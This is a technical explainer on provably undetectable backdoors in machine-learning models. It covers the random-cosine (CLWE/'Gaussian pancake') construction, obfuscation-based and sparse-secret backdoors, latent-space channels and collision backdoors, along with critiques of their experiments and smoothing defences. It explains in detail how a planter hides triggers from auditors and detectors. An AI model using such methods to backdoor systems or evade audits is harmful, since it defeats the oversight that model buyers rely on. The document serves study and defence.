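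### Learning with random cosines

The proof concerns a simple learning method, random Fourier features (RFF), which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. An RFF classifier is a network with one hidden layer of *m* cosine units. For an input *x* with *D* coordinates, its decision is

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ_*i* *w*_*i* cos(2π(⟨*g*_*i*, *x*⟩ + *b*_*i*)) )

Here ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of *g* and *x*. The algorithm draws each of the *D* coordinates of every *g*_*i* from the standard normal distribution and each phase *b*_*i* uniformly between 0 and 1, and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights *w*_*i*, and can use any method of fitting a linear classifier to the *m* cosine values. With enough random cosines, the result approximates that of a much slower method that compares each new input with the training examples and gives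 nearby ones more weight.

In RFF, the first-layer weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and training never changes them. The planter therefore knows exactly which distribution the backdoored weights must imitate. With most networks the planter wouldn't know this, because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights.

### Flipping every cosine at once

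The planter chooses a secret key *s*, a vector with as many coordinates as the input. He then draws each *g*_*i* so that its inner product with the key, ⟨*g*_*i*, *s*⟩, is close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. He triggers the backdoor by adding the key to an input.

The function cos(2π*t*) repeats whenever *t* grows by 1 and changes sign whenever *t* grows by ½. If the projection is exactly *j* + ½ for a whole number *j*, then

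cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x* + *s*⟩ + *b*)) = cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*) + 2π*j* + π) = −cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*))

Every cosine changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. The planter therefore doesn't need to tamper with training, and a client gets no protection from the backdoor by asking for an output layer trained to be certifiably robust.

Here is an example with three features. The second column of numbers gives the fractional part of ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*, which is how far through its period the cosine is before the planter adds the key.

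| Feature | Output weight | Point in period | Cosine at *x* | Exact projection | Cosine at *x* + *s* | Noisy projection | Cosine at *x* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 | 3.52 | −0.73 |
| 2 | −2/3 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −1.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.85** | | **−0.85** | | **−0.69** |

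The sum goes from 0.85 to −0.85 with exact half-integers and to −0.69 with small errors in the projections, so the decision flips in both cases. If the sum had started at 0.1, errors of this size could have prevented the flip.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained classifier leaves a margin. If the output weights have total length 1, as in the example, the sum at every valid input must be at least 1/*m*^*a* in size for some constant *a*. The errors can change the sum by at most a constant times √*m* times the largest error in a projection, so the planter makes the errors small enough to keep this change below the margin. The proof doesn't cover inputs closer to the decision boundary, but the planter could probably flip the classification of those with ordinary adversarial examples.

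### Gaussian pancakes

The planter now needs weights that have these projections and still look like standard normal draws. Goldwasser and colleagues take them from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced as a variant of a standard problem in cryptography. A CLWE instance is a long list of pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a vector of *n* standard normal numbers. In the planted case,

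*z* = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

The vector *u* is a secret direction of length 1, γ sets how quickly *z* cycles as *y* moves in that direction, and *e* is normal noise with a small standard deviation β. "Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. In the null case, *z* is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of *y*. The task is to tell which case the list comes from. If the pairs included the discarded whole-number part, the task would be ordinary linear regression, which is easy.

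Suppose we keep only the pairs with *z* very close to ½ and then discard *z*. In the null case, the remaining vectors are plain Gaussian. In the planted case, their projections on the key *s* = γ*u* are all close to half-integers, so the vectors lie in thin parallel layers, about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who could tell pancakes from plain Gaussian vectors could solve CLWE by filtering the pairs this way. Bruna and colleagues prove this for *z* close to 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof also works for ½.

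Goldwasser and colleagues set γ = 2√*n*. With *n* = 100, the layers are 0.05 apart in a cloud a few units across.

To limit how many input coordinates the trigger changes, the planter chooses a constant *c* and sets *n* = *D*^(1/*c*). He picks *n* of the *D* coordinates at random, draws the first-layer weights at those coordinates from the pancake distribution, and draws the rest from the normal distribution as usual. The key is zero outside the chosen coordinates, so adding it to an input changes only those *n* coordinates and moves the input a distance of 2√*n*.

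Changing fewer coordinates also makes the underlying problem easier, which the asymptotic statement does not show. With *D* = 10,000 and *c* = 4, the key changes only 10 coordinates and has length 6.3, but the proof then relies on a 10-dimensional problem, which is far too small to be infeasible. With *c* = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates, so the problem is much harder but the trigger is more conspicuous.

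### From an auditor to an algorithm for lattices

Suppose an auditor can tell backdoored RFF models from honest ones with advantage *δ*. Someone who has *m* vectors, and wants to know whether they are plain or come from pancakes, could use her as follows:

1. Place the coordinates of each vector at *n* randomly chosen positions out of *D*, the same positions for every vector, and fill the other positions with normal draws.
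2. Use the results as the first layer of a network, and draw the phases.
3. Train the output weights in the honest way.
4. Give the auditor the finished model and the data, and repeat her verdict.

A model built from plain vectors has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, and a model built from pancake vectors has exactly the planter's distribution. The procedure therefore tells the two kinds of vector apart with the same advantage *δ*, which must be negligible if that task is infeasible. The corresponding argument for the signature backdoor applied only to an auditor who produced a triggering input, while this one applies even to an auditor who only gives a verdict, whatever her reasons.

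The evidence that CLWE is infeasible to solve comes from lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of some basis vectors. One lattice problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or longer than that by a large factor. Bruna and colleagues show that any efficient algorithm for CLWE with γ ≥ 2√*n*, and with γ/β no larger than a polynomial in *n*, would give an efficient quantum algorithm for such problems. The quantum algorithm would work for every lattice, even if the CLWE algorithm worked only for randomly chosen keys. A planter cannot make CLWE harder by choosing a special key direction, because a solver can first rotate the samples at random, which turns any direction into a random one.

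The two papers use different units. Bruna and colleagues' "standard Gaussian" has a variance of 1/2π in each coordinate instead of 1. In the units used here, their condition becomes γ ≥ 0.8√*n*, which Goldwasser and colleagues' choice of 2√*n* meets.

Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, removed the need for a quantum algorithm in the argument. They reduce the older Learning With Errors problem, which involves solving noisy linear equations modulo a whole number, directly to CLWE. An efficient auditor would therefore threaten the encryption schemes that governments are adopting to withstand quantum computers. Combined with earlier work, their reduction shows that CLWE is hard if lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers, although the lattices then have only about √*n* dimensions. They also prove hardness for keys with few nonzero coordinates,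 the kind the backdoor uses.

### What an auditor might try

Spectral tests look for a direction in which vectors vary more or less than they should. They can expose poisoned data, but pancakes have almost exactly the normal variance in every direction, including that of the key, because the layers are so fine that moving each point to its nearest layer barely affects the spread. In Bruna and colleagues' units, the variance along the key differs from normal by an amount of order γ²·exp(−πγ²). Detecting so small a difference takes a number of samples exponential in γ², which is exponential in *n* when γ is 2√*n*. If γ grew more slowly than √*n*, the test would take less than exponential time, so the planter can't make the layers much coarser without making the test faster.

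Bruna and colleagues also prove a result that needs no unproven assumption. At this γ, any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the samples, such as means, variances and correlations, needs exponentially many of them, even if each is extremely precise. Much of the weight analysis in TrojAI used summaries of this sort.

That result doesn't cover lattice algorithms, which are the reason the planter needs noise. Suppose every projection on the key were exactly a half-integer. An auditor could add and subtract rows of the first layer, an even number in total, until she got an extremely short vector. Its projection on the key would have to be a whole number, since an even number of halves makes a whole. But such a short vector can't have a projection as large as 1, so the projection must be zero and the vector perpendicular to the key. Enough such vectors would reveal the key's direction.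 Bruna and colleagues show that LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, solves noiseless CLWE efficiently. However, it has to use each row an enormous number of times, which magnifies any noise until the projection could be anything. The planter can therefore avoid being caught by accepting slightly inexact projections, and so an imperfect trigger, if CLWE is infeasible.

Labelled example models, which helped TrojAI entrants so much, don't help here. The backdooring algorithm is public and efficient, so an auditor can choose her own keys and train a thousand honest and a thousand backdoored models herself. The theorem already covers this case, because a detector learned from examples with fresh keys would solve CLWE. Even if the planter used one key for all his models, labels would not help an auditor who had only the weights. The first layers of those models would be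 more samples from the same pancake distribution, and the CLWE assumption already allows her any polynomial number of samples.

No efficient trigger inversion method can reliably find the key, even though the same change works on every input, as it does with a sticker trigger but not with a signature. An honest model almost certainly has no single short vector that flips every decision, so an efficient search that reliably found the key would distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, which the reduction rules out. The three-feature example shows how a search that follows gradients goes wrong. Adding half the key moves the features by 1.75, −0.75 and 0.25 periods and raises the weighted sum from 0.85 to 1.34, so the model is more confident in its original answer halfway to the trigger than it was at the start.

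### One pair gives away the key

The backdoor is fully replicable, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the planter alters it can subtract one from the other to get the key. In the loan example, a customer who buys an altered application and keeps the original can then alter all his friends' applications.

The bank can use the same pair of applications to prove that the model has a backdoor. It can project the first-layer weights onto the difference between the two. In an honest model, the fractional parts of the projections would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but here they all cluster around ½. In a network with a thousand units, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. So although no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor from the model alone, a single careless use makes it easy to demonstrate.

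The signature backdoor does not have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They consider program obfuscation an obvious approach but point out that its standard guarantee is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable.

### What the proof requires of the model

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn from a known Gaussian distribution and are not changed by training. In an ordinary deep network, training changes every layer, and nobody knows the exact distribution of the weights that honest training would produce. Planting pancakes in the initial weights of such a network might work, but this proof doesn't show that the trigger would survive training. Later constructions extend the approach to trained networks.

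Further training is a problem for the same reason. If a client runs gradient descent on the first layer of a backdoored RFF model, the projections on the key may drift away from half-integers. When *n* = 100, the key has length 20, so a change of 0.0125 in a unit's weights along the key's direction shifts its cosine by a quarter of a period, enough to ruin that unit's contribution. Training that doesn't use the key may rarely move the weights in that direction, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave this question open.

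The planter also needs inputs to which he can add arbitrary real numbers. Each altered coordinate changes by about 2 on average, whatever *n* is. This could work for a list of sensor readings, but is less likely to work for a form with a postcode and a date of birth.

### A variant with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box construction to show that the approach does not depend on cosines. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first-layer weights are again drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model returns "yes" if the average output of the units exceeds a threshold chosen from the data.

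The planter draws the weights from a Gaussian with slightly more variance in one secret direction *ν*, which has only a few nonzero coordinates. To trigger the backdoor, he adds a multiple of *ν* to the input. This makes the inputs to the ReLUs more variable. Because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, the added variance raises the average output above the threshold. The backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes".

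Telling these weights from honest ones is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction of extra variance that involves few coordinates. Its assumed difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture, under which no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of *n* people, where any two people know each other with probability one half, from a similar network in which someone has secretly introduced all the members of a group of far fewer than √*n* people to each other. Researchers widely believe this conjecture, but it concerns random instances and lacks the worst-case support that lattices give CLWE. Spectral tests also measure this extra variance, so the planter has to keep it small and can't use many more units than the input has coordinates.

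The key matters less here than in the cosine version, because an outsider can get most of the effect without it. In an honest network of this kind, the average output is the length of the input divided by √(2π), which is 0.40 for an input of length 1. Adding any vector of length 3 at right angles to the input raises the average to 1.26. In a backdoored network with twice the normal variance along *ν*, adding 3*ν* raises it to 1.74. Goldwasser and colleagues offer the construction as an illustration and say they did not try to optimise it.

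### An implementation and its measurements

For four years the RFF backdoor existed only as algorithms and proofs. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with standard scientific software and measured its behavior. They drew the pancake weights both with an approximate method that generates candidates and discards most of them, and with an exact formula. The finished model contains no code that checks for a trigger.

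The main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that changed 10 of them, 1,200 cosine units and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored model's decisions.

Collins and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 100% to the noise. Their program accepted projections within 0.1 of a half-integer, so with 1,200 units the worst-case error in the weighted sum was about √1,200 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5, which is too large for the proof to apply. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% of decisions with the approximate method and 99.9% with the exact one. They also report that, with the looser tolerance, the flip rate rises steadily as the worst-case error falls, but their results don't quite fit this. In one series of runs, doubling the number of units to 2,400 increased the worst-case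 error to 4.9 but also raised the flip rate from 84.3% to 96.3%. The errors of different units probably cancel to a large extent, which the worst-case formula doesn't account for.

A random vector of the same kind as the key flipped 48.9% of decisions. Collins and colleagues correctly take this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the right key, but it also means that anyone could flip a given decision by trying a few random vectors. If the attempts are independent, four of them will all fail only about 7% of the time. This is probably hard to avoid in the construction, because the layers must be fine to stay hidden. That makes the key long compared with the period of the cosine, and a random step of that length scrambles the features. The key lets its owner flip a decision on the first attempt without testing the result, but in this experiment outsiders could flip decisions too.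 Bogdanov and colleagues' objection to the signature backdoor, that nobody had compared the planted adversarial examples with those an outsider could find, has more force here.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests for traces of the backdoor. Two checked whether the first-layer weights followed a normal distribution, one looked for unusual directions of variance in those weights, and three compared the outputs of the backdoored and clean models. None found a significant difference. They repeated one of the weight tests and one of the output tests on ten combinations of input size, key size and number of units, with the same result.

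These tests were a useful check for programming errors, such as weights on the wrong scale, and they found none. They provide almost no evidence about whether the backdoor is undetectable, because they could not realistically detect correctly drawn pancakes. Even for the smallest key in the experiments, which changed five coordinates, the difference in variance along the key is below 10^(−160) according to Bruna and colleagues' formula. No test of variance could detect that difference with 1,200 units, or with any number of units that a computer could store.

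Collins and colleagues tried to check their tests' sensitivity by comparing two clean models, and again found no significant difference. But that comparison measures false alarms. To measure sensitivity, they would have needed a model with a cruder backdoor that a good test should catch, such as one with much coarser layers.

They also expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates, and were reassured to find no such trend. But in the proof, hardness comes from the number of coordinates that the key changes, so the models with the smallest keys should be the easiest to break.

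A lattice attack would have been a more demanding test. In theory, the backdoor is safe if the noise shrinks like a power of 1/*n*, but LLL can find it if the noise is exponentially small. This distinction means very little at *n* = 10, where Collins and colleagues' rule for choosing the noise gives β = 10^(−4) with the tighter tolerance, which is smaller than 2^(−10). An auditor who ran LLL, or one of its stronger successors, on these models might well recover the key. The paper reports no such attempt, though it warns readers not to treat the sizes it tested as cryptographically meaningful.

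Even a much larger experiment could not confirm the theorem. Testing an auditor on 1,000 backdoored and 1,000 clean models would give an estimate of its advantage only to within about 0.04. A successful attack at one size would not refute the theorem either, because the planter could use a larger *n*. Judging models of a given size would require estimating how long the best known attack takes at that *n* and noise level, which Collins and colleagues did not do.

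## Newer constructions for deep and pre-trained networks

The random-feature proof relies on knowing the distribution of honest weights, which nobody knows for the networks in the competitions. To prove a theorem about deep networks, researchers therefore have to define an honest model, and how useful the theorem is to an auditor of ordinary networks depends largely on that definition.

### Obfuscated networks

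In 2024, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues gave the most general theorem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. Given two equally long programs with the same behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled.

A backdoored network and a clean one don't behave identically, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. The standard solution in cryptography is to consider a third program, with a secret check that no input can pass. This program behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. A second assumption, that the output of certain generators looks random, makes the impossible check indistinguishable from one that the key holder can pass.

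The result covers trained networks of any architecture, and also language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in the theorem must contain obfuscated circuits, because the honest procedure converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates it and converts it back into a network. A buyer who had ordered an ordinary ResNet would notice this immediately, whether or not the network had a backdoor. The theorem would matter more if suppliers routinely obfuscated their models, for example to protect trade secrets, but they could hardly do so at present because this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient. The result is purely theoretical, with no experiments on realistic networks.

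### Sparse secrets in pre-trained models

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, from May 2026, starts with an ordinary pre-trained image classifier. The planter changes only the final fully connected layers, which turn an image's features into class scores. The change consists of random noise and a hidden component along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. Adding a faint pattern to an image produces features that point along the secret direction, and the altered layers raise the score of the planter's target class.

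The honest model in the theorem is the same pre-trained classifier with only the noise added. Distinguishing it from the backdoored model is a version of sparse PCA, the problem behind the ReLU variant by Goldwasser and colleagues. If sparse PCA is hard in the relevant range, no efficient auditor with access to all the weights can keep its advantage above a fixed positive constant as the layers get wider. This guarantee is weaker than one of negligible advantage, so an auditor who examines many models from one supplier might still detect the backdoor.

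The proof also has to show that the noisy reference model is clean. The noise can't change the original classifier's decision if it is small enough relative to the margin between the top class's score and the others. In the experiments, the reference model agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the network and data set.

### What the experiments on sparse secrets measured

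The experiments used a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each of the nine combinations of network and dataset had ten backdoored models and ten reference models. The average attack success rate ranged from 60.8% for ResNet-18 on GTSRB to 99.6% for the transformer on CIFAR-10. The reference models assigned 0.3% to 29% of images with the same triggers to the target class, so most of the effect came from the backdoor.

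Three trigger-inversion detectors then examined the models. Adding up their results over the nine combinations gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Reference models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* summarises the results as a mean advantage of 0.12, close to guessing. This fits Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, but UNICORN probably did better than guessing, since a gap as large as 28 to 15 would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred.

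None of the three detectors checks accuracy or analyzes weights, although weight analysis did very well in the competitions. Accuracy alone would have been enough in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If these figures are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who flags every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and flag almost no reference models. The same test would work on ResNet-18 for the other two image datasets. It would be much less useful on the transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy on average.

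This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow while the hidden component stays weak enough relative to the noise. But in the tested models the hidden component was very strong. For the transformers, its variance was at least 6,400 times that of the noise in a single coordinate, while the theorem's limit comes to about 15. Each altered column has 384 coordinates, so its noise has a length of about √384, or 20 units, while the hidden component has a typical length of √6,400, or 80. If an auditor subtracts the original weights, the differences in the ten altered columns will be nearly parallel, which any standard method for finding a dominant direction would show. The proof allows her to know the original weights, so this would break the backdoor under the theorem's own rules.

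The paper justifies its settings on the grounds that the ratio did not increase systematically with layer width. This is consistent with the asymptotic condition but gives no assurance at the sizes tested. The experiments show that a planter can build a working backdoor of this form and that it evades three inversion methods. They provide little evidence that a version weak enough to be hidden would still work.

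### Channels in latent space

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, describes a construction that amplifies a direction already present in the network's internal activations instead of introducing a random one. Any network that separates two classes must have directions that lead from one class to the other. Amplifying such a direction means that a trigger can push images of a chosen source class into a chosen target class. The finished network has the standard architecture and differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer.

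The honest models here are networks trained in the ordinary way, so there is no theorem. The sparse PCA argument requires a random secret direction and weights from a known distribution, and this construction has neither. An auditor can even estimate the direction, since it comes from the boundary between two classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings, still no practical test could tell whether the planter had amplified it, because trained weights already contain many strong directions that reflect ordinary learning. They don't know which settings those are. In their discussion they write of extending a formal guarantee, but in their list of limitations they correctly call the claim conjectural.

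The conjecture also assumes that the auditor can't train her own clean models, because she lacks the data, the computing power or the expertise. This is realistic for many customers of a training service. But it means the conjecture doesn't cover the competitions, where organisers usually gave entrants labelled clean models.

The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image collections (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue), with 16 combinations of network, source class and target class. The triggers worked on 85–100% of source images in the backdoored models, with an average of 93% over the 16 cases. They also worked on 0–96% of images in the clean models, with an average of 53%. In one blood-cell case, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. In one tissue case, it added only four percentage points to a trigger that was already an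 effective adversarial example.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, but Eggen and colleagues counted a backdoor as detected only if the method named the correct target class in at least half of the ten runs. A backdoor found in four of the ten runs would therefore have counted as undetected. Lower accuracy again provides some evidence of the backdoor in ResNet-18, where accuracy fell by up to nine points, from 93% to 84% in one tissue case. The transformers lost at most three points.

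### What counts as an honest model

Eggen and colleagues criticise the sparse-secrets theorem because nobody would obtain its reference models by training. The theorem compares a backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, but an auditor wants to compare the backdoored model with the original or similar models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* anticipates this objection by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how the model behaves. The noisy copy behaves like the original, so a sound detector must classify both as clean. If no efficient detector can distinguish the noisy copy from the backdoored model, any efficient detector that catches the backdoor must also flag harmless models.

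The argument holds for a detector that must correctly classify every model anyone could construct, but most auditors need much less. Suppose a detector flags any network whose final layers contain added noise. It would flag the backdoored models and the noisy copies equally often, as the theorem requires, but it would raise no false alarms in practice if nobody publishes noisy copies. In a competition with ordinary clean models, it could have an AUC of 1 without contradicting the theorem.

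Whether such a detector is possible depends on what the auditor can compare the model with. If the planter altered a well-known public model, the auditor can find the noise by subtracting the published weights. If the supplier trained the model privately, only the supplier has the original, and a little noise in a few columns may be impossible to detect. The theorem is therefore more relevant to private models than to the public ones that are its main example.

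### Backdoors that even an unlimited auditor cannot detect

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a form of undetectability that holds however much computing power the auditor has. The total variation distance between their honest and backdoored models tends to zero, and this distance limits any auditor's advantage in telling them apart.

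Their backdoor lets the key holder change an input while barely changing the output, whereas the others use a small change to the input to alter the output a lot. Two inputs that the network should separate therefore get almost identical outputs. Such a pair, called a collision, could for example defeat a system that relies on a network to tell images apart.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

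- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes, and it compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so a collision can only come from the first layer.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The planter tampers only with the random numbers that determine the first layer. The key is a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost to zero, so adding the key to any input barely changes the output.

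An auditor with unlimited time could find such a key by trying all 2^*n* lists, but this would not show that a key had been planted, because honest matrices have such keys too. Planting changes how often each matrix occurs, making it more likely in proportion to its number of keys. If half of all honest matrices had 9 keys and half had 11, the proportions after planting would be 45% and 55%, and no auditor could have an advantage above 0.05. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys varies little from one matrix to another.

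The argument uses lattice problems only to show that outsiders can't find collisions. For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, keys exist that shrink each output to roughly 2^(−100) of its usual size, while the best known efficient method shrinks it to roughly 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the smallest output difference an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the smallest the key holder can achieve. The strength of their backdoor is at least about 2^(*n*/*m*)/√(*nm*), divided by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. In this example, the strength is very large if the distortion is moderate.

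However, the advantage can be of order √(*m*/*n*), which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Summing the squares of all the weights is enough to achieve this, because each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along the key, which lowers the sum by about *m* on average. The paper's demonstration compresses small pictures of clothing from 784 numbers to 256. For honest matrices of this size, the sum averages 200,704 with a standard deviation of 634. For backdoored ones, the average is about 256 lower, which gives an advantage of about 0.16 and an AUC of 0.61. If a supplier delivered 20 such models, either all honest or all backdoored with independent keys, adding up their sums would raise the AUC to about 0.90. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the AUC for one model is only 0.52.

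The demonstration is also too small for the theorem to guarantee a useful backdoor. Ignoring constants, 2^(784/256) is about 8 and √(784 × 256) is 448, so the guaranteed strength is below one. Bogdanov and colleagues can make collisions much closer than the theorem guarantees, but they leave the resulting total variation distance to future work. They also tried three methods of finding keys in single matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. None got lower than 0.03, while the planted keys gave about 10^(−10). Honest matrices of that size almost certainly have no keys that good, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could distinguish them from matrices with planted keys. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that efficient auditors couldn't, but have not proved it.

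The theorem does not cover classifiers, because a network that ends in ten class scores has to compress its features somewhere after the first layer, which breaks the second condition. The clothing network therefore outputs a long list of features, and a separate linear classifier identified the garment from these features about 89% of the time.

### How strong was the random-feature backdoor?

Bogdanov and colleagues also claim that the earlier CLWE-based backdoor has a strength below one, meaning an outsider can efficiently produce better adversarial examples than the key holder can. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

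A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose an outsider moves an input by a distance *r* in a direction chosen without looking at the weights. Each cosine's position in its period shifts by *r* times a standard normal number, and the average correlation between its old and new values is exp(−2π²*r*²). At *r* = ½ that is 0.7%, so the new output is almost unrelated to the old one, and about half of such moves should change the decision. The outsider can put the whole change into a single coordinate, whereas the key has length 20 and changes 100 coordinates when *n* = 100. The flips that Collins and colleagues got from random vectors fit this calculation.

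In the construction's defence, adversarial examples can be judged by their effect on the output as well as by their length. A change made with the key leaves the model as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one, while a change an outsider makes without the key usually produces a weak output with an unpredictable sign. The criticism does not affect the proof of undetectability, but it weakens the loan company example, because an applicant who can query this kind of model has little reason to pay for the key.

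Eggen and colleagues' results on the clean model raise a similar doubt about their backdoor. Their triggers worked more than half the time on that model, which has no backdoor, and an outsider who optimised an input change directly for it might succeed more often.

### Which of these could enter a competition?

| | Kalavasis and colleagues | *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Eggen and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
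|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the planter controls | The whole network | The final fully connected layers | Training and the output layer | Random numbers for the first layer |
| What triggers look like | Inputs that pass a hidden check | One faint pattern for all images | One faint pattern per pair of classes | A change of ±1 in every coordinate, giving a collision |
| What the auditor sees | All weights | All weights, and the original model | All weights, but no clean models | All weights |
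| What the auditor must output | One bit | One bit | One bit | One bit |
| What counts as clean | An obfuscated network without a backdoor | A pre-trained model with added noise | An ordinarily trained model | A network with a fixed Gaussian first layer |
| How success is scored | Advantage of any efficient auditor: negligible (proved) | Advantage of any efficient auditor: tends to zero (proved); three detectors (tested) | Conjecture only; published defences (tested) | Advantage of any auditor: at most about √(*m*/*n*) (proved) |

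Organisers could use the two constructions from May 2026 in a competition like TrojAI. Both produce standard image classifiers that assign triggered images to a chosen class, and TrojAI's rounds already included triggers that work on only one source class. The constructions would fit less well in the evasive track of 2022, where the organisers dictated the triggers, because whoever plants these backdoors needs to choose the trigger. No theorem guarantees that either construction's backdoored models would be hard to distinguish from ordinary clean models. At the published settings, entrants with labelled examples could probably catch many of the ResNet-18 versions from accuracy alone, so the transformers would be a better test.

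The obfuscated networks are too large to build and would stand out among ordinary ones. To include the collision backdoor, a competition would need a new kind of round, in which every clean model also had a fixed Gaussian first layer and an attack succeeded by producing collisions instead of a target class. With enough compression, the theorem would then imply that every entrant's expected AUC is close to 0.5.

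## Removing or blocking a trojan without detecting it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues concluded from their own proofs that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted supplier has to assume it may contain a backdoor, and that researchers should therefore look for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. In the same year, IARPA extended TrojAI from detection to mitigation, aiming to let users deploy a model even after someone had tampered with it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares mitigation without detection to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

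One option is to prevent the supplier from planting a trojan in the first place. A client who specifies the training algorithm can demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran it correctly. The client also has to secure the random numbers used in training, by supplying them, getting a proof that the supplier drew them honestly, or having several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Producing a proof of correct training takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also helps only clients who are buying computing power, because a client who is paying for expertise has no algorithm to specify.

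### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

Smoothing works while the model is in use. For each input *x*, the buyer runs the model on many noisy copies of *x* and averages the answers. Suppose the model *h* returns a score between −1 and 1, and the noise *t* is Gaussian with standard deviation *s* in each of the *D* coordinates. The smoothed score is

*H*(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *t*) over the noise *t*

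Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds:

|*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x′*)| ≤ (*e*√2/*s*) · ‖*x* − *x′*‖

error of *H* ≤ error of *h* + 2*Ls*√*D*

The first bound limits how much a change to the input can move the score, and it holds for any model, even one built maliciously. If *x* and *x′* are close compared with *s*, the noise distributions around them overlap almost completely, so the two averages use nearly the same values. The second bound limits the loss of accuracy, where "error" means the average distance from the true score. It assumes that the true score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Buyers who doubt these assumptions can measure *H*'s accuracy on test data.

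Take *D* = 10,000, *L* = 0.001 and a model with an error of 0.05:

| Noise *s* | Error of *H* is at most | A change of length 0.03 moves the score by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

With *s* = 0.5, a change of length 0.03 can't raise a loan application's score from −0.5 to above −0.27, so the bank still rejects it. More noise gives more protection, but at *s* = 5 the guarantee allows an error of half the scale.

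A change of length 0.03 is tiny, since flipping one yes/no entry from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1. Goldwasser and colleagues choose *L* and *s* as in the first row of the table and conclude that an attacker would have to flip on the order of √*D* entries to affect the score much. That is true for very large *D*, but with an error of 0.05, their bound keeps the effect of one flip below a quarter of a point only once *D* reaches about nine billion. A sharper estimate of how much the clouds overlap reduces this minimum to about 16 million.

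The buyer also has to estimate the average from a sample of runs. By the paper's formula, an estimate with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs per input to get within 0.01 of the average, and about 1,060 to get within 0.1. The number of runs doesn't depend on *D*.

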